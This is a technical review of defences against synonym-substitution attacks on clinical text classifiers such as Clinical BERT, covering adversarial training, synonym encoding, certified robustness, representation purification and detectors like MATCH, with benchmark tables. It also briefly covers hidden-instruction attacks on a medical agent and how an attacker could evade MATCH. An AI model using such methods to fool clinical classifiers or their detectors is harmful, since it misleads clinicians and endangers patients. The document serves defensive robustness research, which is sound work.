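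The simplest form of adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training set. A developer trains a classifier on clean notes, runs an attack such as TextFooler on those notes, and gives each altered note the label of the original. For example, if the attack changes "Patient developed hives" to "Patient developed urticaria", both sentences are labeled "side effect present". The developer then trains a new classifier on the original and altered notes.

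Copying the original note's label to the altered note is safe only if the attack preserved the meaning. If it changed "has chest pain" to "denies chest pain", the new classifier would learn to detect chest pain in notes where the patient denies it.

The altered notes also exploit the old classifier's weak points, and the new classifier may have different ones. Wang and colleagues, who designed the FGPM attack, therefore argue for attacking the model again and again as it trains. Their version of the training minimises

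½ · J(x, y) + ½ · J(x′, y) + ½ · ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

Here x′ is a newly attacked version of the text x, J is the training loss, and F gives the model's raw scores for all the labels. The two J terms penalise mistakes on the clean and the attacked text. The F term penalises any difference between the model's scores for the two texts, even if it labels both correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this on convolutional and recurrent networks, not on encoder models. They also found that two refinements that work well for image classifiers did not help with text classifiers.

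Another form of adversarial training skips real words and shifts the word vectors directly. If X holds the vectors of a text and δ is the shift, the training solves

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum finds the shift, no larger than ε, that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimum adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that worst-case loss, averaged over the training texts. To find δ, the algorithm repeats the step

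δₜ₊₁ = Π[ δₜ + α · g / ‖g‖ ]

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step size, and Π shrinks any shift that has grown larger than ε. The shifted vectors need not match real words, so this form needs no list of synonyms.

The limit ε is hard to set. In the invented vectors from the Text-FGM example, "urticaria" lay 0.11 from "hives" and "beehives" lay 0.89 away. An ε of 0.05 would be too small for training to reach "urticaria", while an ε of 1 would reach it but also teach the model to treat "beehives" like "hives".

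ASCC, a method from 2021, trains over the region that a word's synonyms span. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the vectors of the word and its synonyms, the region contains every weighted average

v′ = Σⱼ wⱼ · uⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

For "hives" with the single synonym "urticaria", the region is the straight line between the two vectors, and "beehives" lies outside it. With two synonyms, the region is usually a triangle. Training searches for the damaging points in the region and reduces the loss there. The result depends on the synonym list. If the list has no synonym for "metformin", the region is a single point and the model isn't trained on other names for the drug.

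### The 2021 benchmark on general text

Early studies of these defences were hard to compare because each let attackers change a different number of words or use a different list of candidate replacements. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 defences on BERT under the same limits. Attackers could try at most 50 candidates per word and had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or above. They could change up to 30% of the words in a news article and 10% in a film review, with at most 50 queries per word of text. The defences could not use the attackers' synonym list.

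The table shows accuracy before and after TextFooler for the plain model and four of the defences.

| Training | News, clean | News, attacked | Reviews, clean | Reviews, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| Shifted vectors, small limit (FreeLB) | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| Shifted vectors, no limit (FreeLB++) | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
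| Synonym regions (ASCC) | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, removes the limit ε on the size of the vector shifts and takes more steps, so the shifts can grow larger. A separate test on news articles with PGD-K, another vector-shifting method, supports the idea that earlier limits were too tight. Raising ε from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2% without reducing clean accuracy.

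Even after training with FreeLB++, models were fooled by TextFooler on 46% of news articles and 51% of film reviews. The advantage of FreeLB++ also depended on the attack. Against BERT-Attack on news, FreeLB++ kept 41.8% accuracy, slightly less than FreeLB's 43.9%.

ASCC's accuracy on attacked news articles rose from 28.2% to 39.0% when Li and colleagues gave it the attacker's synonym list, although its original list already overlapped considerably with the attacker's. A clinical model trained with general-English synonyms would face a bigger mismatch if the attacker took names from UMLS.

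The film reviews were harder to defend than the news articles, probably because they are longer, averaging 208 words compared with 44. If so, a 2,500-word discharge summary should be even harder to defend.

Since 2021, researchers working on medical text have developed faster ways to generate attacks for adversarial training. In *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) took 47 minutes to attack 1,000 medical notes with TextFooler and 12 minutes with their own method. The faster attack was weaker, reducing BioBERT's accuracy to 40.5% rather than 20.1%, but a developer who needs thousands of altered notes may accept a weaker attack to save time.

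### Short medical texts

A developer who wants a robust clinical model could use adversarial training on clinical data, or take a model already adversarially trained on general text and fine-tune it on clinical notes. The published evidence is about adversarial training on medical data.

Moradi and Samwald attacked the training texts of five medical tasks, mixed the attacked texts with the clean ones, and fine-tuned four encoder models from scratch. Averaged across all their experiments, scores rose by 11.3 points on attacked texts and 2.4 points on clean texts. These averages combine three training mixtures, which the table shows separately using their published results for each task.

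| Attacked texts in the training set | Gain on attacked texts | Gain on clean texts |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words only | 11.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Replaced words only | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| Both | 13.2 points | 3.3 points |

The attacks had lowered scores by about 20 points, so training on both misspellings and replaced words recovered about two-thirds of the loss. None of the three rows measures protection against synonyms alone, because Moradi and Samwald tested every model on the same mixture of misspelled and reworded texts. That mixture is probably why training on misspellings appears to work better than training on replaced words.

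The test attacks also came from the same four methods as the training attacks. The texts were different, but a model could learn patterns specific to those methods, such as which neighbouring words they tend to pick from one embedding. The results therefore don't show how the models would handle an attack they weren't trained on, such as BBAEG, which takes drug names from DrugBank.

Moradi and Samwald also don't say whether they attacked the retrained models again or reused the texts that had fooled the original ones. Reusing the old texts would make the defence look stronger than it is, because texts altered to fool one model often fail to fool another, even an undefended one. A fair comparison would include a model retrained on clean data alone.

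The gain on clean texts is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on how Moradi and Samwald ran the attacks. It was largest for the sentence-similarity task, which had 675 training pairs, and smallest for classifying sentences from abstracts, which had 190,000 training samples. This fits their view that attacked texts act partly as extra training data.

### Discharge summaries

In the readmission study, Wang and colleagues compared plain Clinical BERT with an adversarially trained version under Text-FGM. They used adversarial training as a baseline for their own detector.

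| Limit on words changed | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.407 | 0.435 | +0.028 |
| 8% | 0.450 | 0.464 | +0.014 |
| 4% | 0.483 | 0.471 | −0.012 |

Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy under the heavier attacks and slightly reduced it under the lightest. The adversarially trained model's accuracy was below 0.5 under every attack, which is worse than guessing at random between the two labels.

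Wang and colleagues don't describe how they generated the training texts or how many they used, and they had more reason to tune their own detector than a baseline. They don't report the trained model's accuracy on unaltered summaries. The fall at 4% could mean that training weakened the model on all summaries, or it could be random variation between training runs.

The gain may have been much smaller than Moradi and Samwald's because the summaries are far longer than the sentences, Text-FGM isn't limited to synonyms, and many of the readmission predictions were probably already borderline.

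*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) also tests adversarial training on MIMIC-III summaries, using a model that assigns the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes. The model, Clinical-Longformer, can process about 4,000 tokens at once, enough for most of an average summary. The paper repeats the comparison on patients' reviews of medicines, which a model sorts into five satisfaction ratings, and on cancer research abstracts, which a model labels with up to ten biological features of cancer. In adversarial training, 30% of the texts in each batch had been attacked.

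The table gives the F1 scores.

| Texts | Clean, plain | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, plain | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Cancer abstracts | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Adversarial training helped most on the drug reviews. On discharge summaries, it lowered F1 on clean text by four points and appeared to raise F1 under attack by three, from 0.59 to 0.62, but the 0.62 is probably a mistake. For the trained model under attack, Ivankay and colleagues report an average precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) of 0.55 and an average recall (the share of correct labels that the model assigns) of 0.61. Average F1 can't be higher than the midpoint between the two, which is 0.58. If the reported precision and recall are right, the trained model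 did no better under attack than the plain model.

The attack was also mild. During training, it could change at most 0.5% of the words in a summary, or about 12 words in 2,500, with three candidate replacements for each. The test attack probably had the same limit, since it lowered the plain model's F1 by only five points. Wang and colleagues allowed 8 to 32 times as many changes.

### Attacks on the explanation

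Ivankay and colleagues focused mainly on a different kind of attack, which changes the explanation for a prediction but not the predicted label. Many systems explain a prediction by highlighting the words that contributed most to it. A hospital coder might use those highlights to check a proposed diagnosis code. If a small rewording moved the highlights to irrelevant words, the coder could reject a correct code or trust the model for the wrong reason.

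Their attack, also called DARE, ranks words by how strongly a small change to each would alter the explanation. It skips stop words and works down the list, using a masked language model to generate three to five replacements for each word. It discards any replacement that changes the label and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. For each kind of text, Ivankay and colleagues chose the masked language model that best predicted hidden words in it.

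They measure fragility as

r(x) = max over x′ of d[A(x′), A(x)] / d_s(x′, x)

where A is the explanation, d is the distance between two explanations, and d_s is the distance between the two texts according to a model trained on medical sentences. Every x′ must keep the label of x. A high r means that a small change in the text produces a large change in the explanation.

In one review of the antidepressant Zoloft, the attack changed "better or happier" to "better or anything". The model's confidence in its rating stayed at 1.0, but many words that had counted towards the rating now counted against it. "Anything" is not a synonym for "happier", but the medical encoder's similarity score was 0.99. In another review, "the maximum dosage" of metformin became "the recommended dosage", and the similarity score was 1.0. The medical encoder missed the same kind of clinical change that general sentence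 encoders miss.

Ivankay and colleagues tested two training defences. One was ordinary adversarial training, which chooses texts that raise the classification loss L. The other, called FAR, also trains the explanation to stay the same. It first searches for the altered text x′ that maximises

(1 − a) · L(x′, y) + a · d[A(x′), A(x)]

and then adjusts the model to minimise

(1 − b) · L(x′, y) + b · d[A(x′), A(x)]

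The weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. For cancer abstracts, both were 0.85, so the training focused on the explanation. For drug reviews, a was 0 and b was 0.7, so the search targeted only texts that raised the classification loss.

The table shows the cosine similarity between explanations from a method called Integrated Gradients before and after the attack. A value of 1 means the explanation kept the same pattern, and 0 means the two patterns were unrelated.

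| Texts | Plain | Adversarial training | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Drug reviews | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported |

FAR kept explanations more stable than ordinary adversarial training did, including for three explanation methods not used in its training. Clean F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.73 on cancer abstracts but rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on drug reviews.

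Ordinary adversarial training did not improve Integrated Gradients on discharge summaries. The fragility score r fell from 2.8 to 2.5, but only because the altered texts were slightly less similar to the originals, which increases its denominator. The other three methods improved a little. For example, the similarity for explanations based on the model's attention weights rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

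FAR, the more promising defence, has not been tested on hospital discharge summaries, possibly because of its computing demands. It has to keep the calculations from several passes through the model in memory, which Ivankay and colleagues describe as a bottleneck without high-end graphics processors. They also warn that resistance to DARE does not guarantee resistance to a stronger attack.

### Texts that almost fool the classifier

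Zhang and colleagues used attacks to create extra training data for a classifier that sorts medical notes into 18 specialties. They had only 3,140 notes, spread very unevenly among the specialties. When they added texts that TextFooler had altered until BioBERT misclassified them, accuracy on unaltered notes fell from 73.0% to 72.1%. They attribute the drop to the successful attacks pushing the boundary between labels too far.

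Their alternative keeps texts from partway through an attack. The algorithm replaces three words at a time with synonyms from WordNet. It adds the altered note to the training set if the changes lower the probability of the correct specialty without changing the predicted label. It leaves out the final text, which does change the predicted label. This may also exclude some notes whose meaning has changed, though nobody checked.

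Training on these "semi-adversarial" notes raised clean accuracy to 85.6%. Much of that gain came from having more data of any kind, since replacing words with random WordNet synonyms raised accuracy to 80.3%. Training on ordinary attacked texts reduced the number of correctly classified clean notes by only about six out of roughly 630, which is weak evidence against Moradi and Samwald's finding that attacked texts improve clean scores.

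Zhang and colleagues then tested the classifier against four attacks they had not used to generate its training data, a harder test than Moradi and Samwald's. The attacks could change up to 10% of the words.

| Attack | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 20.1% | 65.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 17.2% | 40.9% |
| TextBugger | 40.6% | 66.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 37.4% | 59.6% |

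These are the largest gains in any of the clinical studies, but they come from training combined with an extra layer. The layer adjusts the model's output according to how often each noun appears in each specialty, so "stomach" makes gastroenterology more likely. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the classifier with that layer removed. The layer may make the classifier harder to fool because it counts nouns throughout the note, or it may only interfere with attacks designed for ordinary classifiers.

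The task may also suit the defence, because a note from a stomach clinic is likely to contain many words that point to gastroenterology, while a drug side effect may be mentioned only once.

### Hardening on general text first

Each of these studies ran the adversarial training on the medical task itself. None tested whether a model hardened on general text stays robust after clinical fine-tuning, so a hospital can't assume that a model that resists attacks on film reviews will also resist them on clinical text.

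Ordinary fine-tuning probably weakens a model's resistance to attack somewhat, because it changes the parameters to reduce errors on clean notes, not to preserve that resistance. General text also gives the model little practice with pairs such as "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart". Shifting word vectors might carry over better than training on synonym lists, since it doesn't depend on particular word pairs, but that is a guess.

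Moradi and Samwald publicly released their hardened versions of BioMed-RoBERTa. A researcher could fine-tune one of them on another medical task and compare it with the original under the same attack. This would at least show whether robustness carries over from one medical task to another.

### Medical large language models

There is much less recent evidence on large language models. *Research on Security Enhancement Methods* (Hu, 2026) compares several versions of a medical agent, a language-model system that suggests triage decisions and treatments and answers questions about medicines. Attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time against the plain agent and 18.9% against an adversarially trained one. The trained agent was also more accurate, at 86.0% compared with 76.6%.

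Only a fifth of the test cases involved synonyms or changes in word order. The others included hidden instructions, confusing drug names and false medical evidence. Hu also charts the success rate of each kind of attack against each agent. Rewording succeeded least often against Hu's own system, which adds evidence retrieval and consistency checks, with a success rate of 6.2%. The adversarially trained agent reportedly did not adapt well to hidden instructions, so its overall rate combines results from attacks it handled differently.

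The study omits details that a reader would need to trust or repeat the result. Hu does not name the underlying language model and labels the main comparison a simulation. The training, validation and test sets also total only 9,500 of the stated 10,000 cases. The result is a reason to test adversarial training on medical language models, but it provides little evidence about whether the training would protect one from a synonym search.

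## Do synonym tables, certificates and detectors work on clinical notes?

No published test shows any of these defences reliably stopping a synonym attack on clinical notes. On film reviews and news articles, synonym tables and certificates work well as long as the attacker uses the defender's synonym list. The only detector tested on discharge summaries caught just over 60% of heavily altered summaries and wrongly flagged about 20% of unaltered ones.

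### One code for every synonym

Synonym encoding rewrites a text before classification, using a table that assigns each group of synonyms one code, usually the most common word in the group. If "hives" and "urticaria" share the code "hives", then "Patient developed urticaria" becomes "Patient developed hives", and the classifier has to give both sentences the same label.

Wang, Jin and colleagues build the table from a counter-fitted embedding. The algorithm goes through the dictionary from the most common word to the rarest. For each word that has no code yet, it finds up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5. If any neighbour already has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code. The algorithm then gives the word's code to any neighbours that still lack one. The developer trains the classifier on the encoded texts in the usual way.

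The table shows BERT's accuracy with and without the encoder, before and after a genetic attack.

| Texts | Clean, plain | Clean, encoded | Attacked, plain | Attacked, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |
| News articles | 94.6% | 94.1% | 58.5% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers questions | 77.7% | 76.2% | 15.7% | 66.4% |

On the film reviews, adversarial training reached only 57.4% under the same attack. But the attacks and the encoder drew their synonyms from the same embedding, so the encoder could undo most of the attacker's changes. An attacker with a different list could use more words that the encoder doesn't group together.

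The encoder can also merge words that differ in meaning. Suppose "moderate" is within the distance limit of both "mild" and "severe", but "mild" and "severe" are too far apart to be neighbours. All three words end up with the same code, whichever one the algorithm reaches first. The classifier then can't distinguish mild narrowing of a heart valve from severe narrowing.

Wang, Jin and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words from the dictionary, and a convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This result is weak evidence about clinical labels that depend on one word.

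### Random replacement

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, object that a fixed table gives the classifier too little variety, and that an encoded text may still be far from anything in the training set. Instead, each time a training text comes up, their algorithm picks a replacement rate between a minimum and a maximum and swaps that share of the words, chosen at random, for random synonyms. The classifier therefore trains on a different version of the text in each round. The algorithm does the same to every new text before classification, which may also replace some of the attacker's words.

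Wang and Wang's defence raised an LSTM's accuracy on film reviews under the PWWS attack from 26.3% to 82.2%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.8% to 87.0%. They tested only LSTMs and convolutional networks, and none of their texts were medical.

Because the replacements are random, the same note could receive different labels on two runs. That would be awkward in a hospital, where someone may need to reproduce a result months later. Fixing the random choices for each note or averaging over many runs would solve this.

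### Do medical terms fit into a synonym table?

In their readmission study, Wang, Park and colleagues argue that synonym encoding would be hard to apply to clinical notes because their many proper nouns make synonym sets difficult to build. They did not test this claim.

The argument is only partly convincing, because an attacker can't replace a surgeon's name with a synonym if it has none. The main difficulty is that a general-English table lacks many medical names and can't match a single word to a phrase, such as "cardiomegaly" to "enlarged heart".

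A medical vocabulary such as UMLS could help with both. An entity linker would replace each medical phrase with its concept identifier, so the classifier would receive the same code for "atrial fibrillation", "AF" and "AFib". Researchers already build classifiers this way. *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients with diabetes using machine learning* represents each MIMIC-III record as an unordered collection of UMLS identifiers. *Medical subdomain classification of clinical notes* uses identifiers from 15 categories that two clinicians selected. But no study appears to have tested this mapping as a defence against a synonym attack.

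UMLS probably has gaps in its synonym groups. Human editors group the names with help from software that compares spellings, and *UBERT* (Wijesiriwardene, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) calls this process error-prone. *Impact of Translation on Biomedical Information Extraction* describes a physician's review of 100 errors from each of two programs that match terms to UMLS. In 24 of one program's errors and 39 of the other's, the program had found a true synonym that UMLS lists under a different identifier. For example, UMLS lists "echocardiography" as C0013516 and "cardiac ultrasound" as C1655737.

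These are shares of the errors, not of all terms, so such pairs may be uncommon. But an attacker can search for them and needs only a few. Swapping "echocardiography" for "cardiac ultrasound" would give the classifier a different code for the same test, and nothing in the codes shows that they are related.

Other terms have several possible identifiers. *Clinical Term Normalization Using Learned Edit Patterns and Subconcept Matching* found that exact matching against UMLS and training examples handled most clinical terms, but that terms with more than one plausible concept were a major source of error. Human annotators also struggled with these terms, and agreed on only 74.2% of terms in the dataset.

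A developer could close some gaps by merging related identifiers. *CUI-Curate* gives the example of a heart failure group that includes chronic, congestive and left-sided heart failure. Merging these would do little harm to a classifier that looks for any heart failure, but a diagnosis-coding model might need the distinctions it removes.

Ming and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a test, using an article classifier. They compared adversarial training with masking, which hides words from the model during training. With every medical term in their main test set replaced, the F1 score was 0.576 for the adversarially trained model, 0.601 for the masked model and 0.604 for a model trained with both. Making the model less dependent on particular terms therefore seems to help, but hiding the disease from a diagnosis-coding model would remove the evidence for the code.

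### Removing the names of the labels

Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, also removed words that their classifier relied on too much. The classifier, a convolutional network, sorts pathology reports into 25 cancer types, with labels such as "breast", "lung" and "kidney". Adding "breast" three times to the end of every report cut the classifier's F1 score from 0.96 to 0.23. Replacing every label name in the reports with "breast" cut it to 0.38.

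Their defence filters the label names out of the text. On clean reports, the filtered classifier scored 0.954, less than one point below the original classifier. Under every attack they tried, it scored between 0.954 and 0.959. Such stable scores are expected because the attacks change only words that the filter removes.

For the same reason, the defence doesn't address synonyms. Replacing "lung" with "breast" makes the report wrong about the patient instead of rewording it. A synonym attack would change the words that the defence doesn't delete, such as "mammary" or "carcinoma". But the small loss on clean reports shows that pathology reports contain plenty of other evidence about the type of cancer.

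### How a certificate works

All of these defences might fail against a better search. Certified robustness is a proof that no permitted substitution can change the label of a given text. Early certification methods for text calculated the range of values each layer of a network could produce, which was impractical for models as large as BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) introduced a method that needs only the classifier's outputs.

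SAFER turns the classifier f into a smoothed classifier that averages over random rewrites. Each word w has a pool D(w) of similar words. To make a random rewrite z of a text x, the algorithm replaces every word with one drawn at random from its pool, which may be the word itself. The smoothed score of a label c is the share of rewrites that receive it:

g(x, c) = P(f(z) = c)

The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest score. The attacker chooses replacements from the candidate set S(w), and the proof depends on how much the pools of a word and its possible replacements overlap. The smallest overlap for a word w is

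q(w) = min over w′ in S(w) of |D(w) ∩ D(w′)| / |D(w)|

Suppose "hives" and "urticaria" each have a pool of 100 words and share 95 of them, so q is 0.95. A random draw from either pool lands on a shared word 95% of the time, and each shared word has the same chance of being drawn from either pool. In those cases, the attacker's change doesn't affect the rewrite.

If the attacker changes R words, the draws for all of them land on shared words with a probability of at least q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R, because the algorithm draws each word independently. The scores can differ only in the remaining cases. For any label c, therefore,

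|g(x′, c) − g(x, c)| ≤ b, where b = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

To cover every choice of R words, the calculation uses the R smallest overlaps in the text. In the worst case, the correct label y loses b and the runner-up r gains b. The label is safe if

g(x, y) − g(x, r) > 2b

If every word has an overlap of 0.95, five changes give b = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, so a sentence is certified only if the margin between its top two labels exceeds 0.452. A sentence that scores 0.80 for "side effect present" and 0.20 for "no side effect" has a margin of 0.60 and is certified. If the scores were 0.70 and 0.30, the margin of 0.40 would be too small, although the attack might still fail.

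| Words changed | b | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.226 | 0.452 |
| 13 | 0.487 | 0.973 |
| 14 | 0.512 | 1.025 |
| 200 | 0.99996 | almost 2 |

The margin can't be larger than 1, so at this overlap the method can't certify any text against 14 or more changes. An attack that changes 8% of the words in a 2,500-word discharge summary makes 200 changes.

The scores are also estimates, which Ye and colleagues compute from 5,000 random rewrites per text. They add a safety allowance so that each certificate is correct with 99% confidence. With two labels, the allowance raises the required margin by about 0.046. A hospital would have to run its classifier 5,000 times to certify one note.

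### Can a certificate cover a long note?

With BERT, SAFER nonetheless certified 87.35% of IMDB film reviews, which are long, as correctly classified even if the attacker could replace every word with any synonym on the list. TextFooler had cut an undefended BERT's accuracy on these reviews from 91% to 20.1%.

This is possible because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. Ye and colleagues link each word to its synonyms, then to their synonyms, and so on. If the whole chain has fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the full chain as its pool. Because these pools are identical, swapping one word in the chain for another adds nothing to b, and a text can contain hundreds of such words and still pass.

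Medical vocabularies could suit this approach, since the names for each concept already form a closed group. But the proof covers only one-for-one word replacements from a known list, so it doesn't apply when "cardiomegaly" becomes "enlarged heart" unless software first turns each phrase into a single unit without error.

The size of the pools also affects how many texts can be certified. Using a convolutional network, Ye and colleagues certified 65.6% of film reviews with pools of up to 20 words and 81.2% with pools of up to 100. With pools of up to 1,000 words, the certified share fell to 65.1% and accuracy on clean reviews dropped from 88.1% to 67.5%, presumably because the random rewrites changed the original meaning too much.

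A certificate is also useful only if its synonym list is accurate. If the list included "hypotension" as a synonym for "hypertension", a certificate for a diagnosis-coding model would prove that the model assigns the same label to notes about low and high blood pressure, which would be a fault.

Nobody appears to have published certificates for clinical notes. The latest paper on certificates against word substitution, *S-GBT* (2026), covers general text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* tests a related defence, also on general text, using collections such as Yahoo! Answers.

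### A defence without a synonym list

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, avoid synonym lists altogether. Their method, PuRe, changes how the model represents a text. It finds the direction v that accounts for most of the size of the token vectors in that text, then removes that direction from every vector. If X is the table of vectors, with one row per token, and v has length 1, the step is

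X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

As an invented example, suppose three tokens have the vectors (3, 1), (4, 0) and (3, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0), so PuRe leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). The small differences between the tokens now stand out, but the middle token has lost all its information.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the dominant direction mostly reflects common words and gives attackers a predictable weak spot. The developer includes this step when fine-tuning the model and doesn't need any attacked texts. The table shows accuracy on short film reviews before and after TextFooler attacks.

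| Model and defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain | 92.1% | 6.3% |
| BERT with SAFER | 91.8% | 7.6% |
| BERT with PuRe | 90.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5, plain | 93.5% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 with PuRe, one direction removed | 91.4% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 with PuRe, three directions removed | 91.2% | 13.2% |

SAFER barely helped here, despite its strong certificates on longer reviews. This is most likely because TextFooler used replacements from outside SAFER's list, which the certificates don't cover. A hospital that certified its model against UMLS synonyms could have the same problem if an attacker used another source of replacements.

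PuRe did better, but TextFooler still made BERT misclassify two-thirds of the reviews it had originally classified correctly. The gain was much smaller on Qwen2.5, a generative model, so PuRe may offer little protection to medical large language models with similar designs. None of the study's eight datasets was medical, and it is unknown whether the dominant direction in a discharge summary carries information that a classifier needs.

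### Detecting altered text

A detector flags notes that appear altered so a person can check them, without changing the classifier. The simplest detector, a spelling checker, catches the misspelling "hvies" but misses "urticaria" as a replacement for "hives", because it only tests whether each word exists. It might flag an unusual synonym such as "clozapinum", but it would also flag many genuine drug names and abbreviations.

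Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discriminate Adversarial Examples by Sensitivity Inconsistency in IoHT Systems*, detect attacks from the classifier's behaviour. An attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, so the altered text tends to sit just across the boundary between two labels. Hiding one important word can then easily change the label back, while the label of a normal text should be more stable.

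The detector uses gradients to find the k most important words and hides each in turn. For each word, it records

s × JSD(p, p′)

where p and p′ are the classifier's label probabilities before and after hiding the word. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. The sign s is 1 if the label stays the same and −1 if it changes. A second classifier learns from these k numbers to separate altered texts from normal ones.

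The detector caught 97.2% of film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, and wrongly flagged about 5% of unaltered ones. It still caught more than 85% of altered texts when the attack, the model and the texts all differed from those in training. The detector is presented as protection for health systems, but it was tested only on reviews and news.

The assumption that normal texts are stable may not hold for clinical text. In the earlier invented sentence about metformin, removing "nausea" lowered the probability of a side effect from 0.91 to 0.38. If hiding the word had the same effect, the detector would record −0.17 for "nausea" and 0.003 for "severe". The sentence would look suspicious even though nobody had altered it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that detection was weaker on short texts, where each word matters more. The readmission model may have a similar problem with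 long texts, since many of its predictions are probably borderline.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one note in 1,000 were altered, a detector with the same error rates as on film reviews would probably catch it, but would also flag about 50 unaltered notes. Staff who found nothing wrong in 50 notes might stop checking carefully.

### Comparing the note with the patient's record

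Wang, Park and colleagues designed MATCH, a detector specifically for clinical notes, which checks the discharge summary against the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. If an attack made the summary of a high-risk patient look low-risk, these measurements would still indicate a high risk.

MATCH uses two models that predict readmission separately. Clinical BERT reads the summary, and a smaller network reads 90 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, from the last 120 hours before discharge. Each model produces a list of features just before its final prediction. The two lists aren't directly comparable, so MATCH learns two projections, p₁ and p₂, that bring the features of the same patient as close together as possible. It learns them from clean records only. If F₁(m₁) and F₂(m₂) are the features from the summary and the measurements, MATCH flags the summary when

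‖p₁(F₁(m₁)) − p₂(F₂(m₂))‖ > δ

The developer sets δ so that a chosen share of clean summaries passes. MATCH compares features instead of words, so it needs no synonym list and could flag a synonym that kept the meaning but misled Clinical BERT.

Wang, Park and colleagues report that MATCH caught more than 60% of the summaries altered by Text-FGM, with up to 16% of the words changed, while flagging 20% of the clean ones. It was less effective when the attack changed fewer words. Combining MATCH with a spelling checker made detection almost perfect for misspellings.

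To compare the detector with adversarial training, they also converted its output into an accuracy by reversing Clinical BERT's prediction whenever MATCH flagged a summary. The last column below, calculated from the undefended accuracy, shows the accuracy from reversing every prediction without a detector.

| Limit on words changed | No defence | MATCH | Every prediction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
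| 16% | 0.407 | 0.525 | 0.593 |
| 8% | 0.450 | 0.523 | 0.550 |
| 4% | 0.483 | 0.522 | 0.517 |

MATCH did better than adversarial training, which reached an accuracy of at most 0.471, but it stayed far below the 0.672 that Clinical BERT achieved on clean summaries. Under the two heavier attacks, reversing every prediction would have scored higher than MATCH. The attacks had pushed accuracy below 0.5, where reversing predictions helps even if they are poorly chosen. The detection rates are therefore better evidence for MATCH than these accuracies.

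Reversing flagged predictions would also lower accuracy on clean summaries, from 0.672 to about 0.60 if MATCH flagged 20% of them regardless of whether the prediction was right. It would be more sensible for a hospital to send flagged summaries to a person, but that person would then have to review one in five clean summaries.

MATCH assumes that the attacker can't change the numerical record. That is plausible for an attacker at an outside dictation company, but less so for an insider who can edit the whole record. The numbers also have to contain some of the same information as the note. Laboratory results may reveal failing kidneys, but they can't show which kidney has a tumour, and a tweet about a drug side effect comes with no measurements.

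Wang, Park and colleagues tested MATCH only against attacks designed to fool Clinical BERT, not to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about MATCH could search for replacements that change the prediction while keeping the distance below δ.
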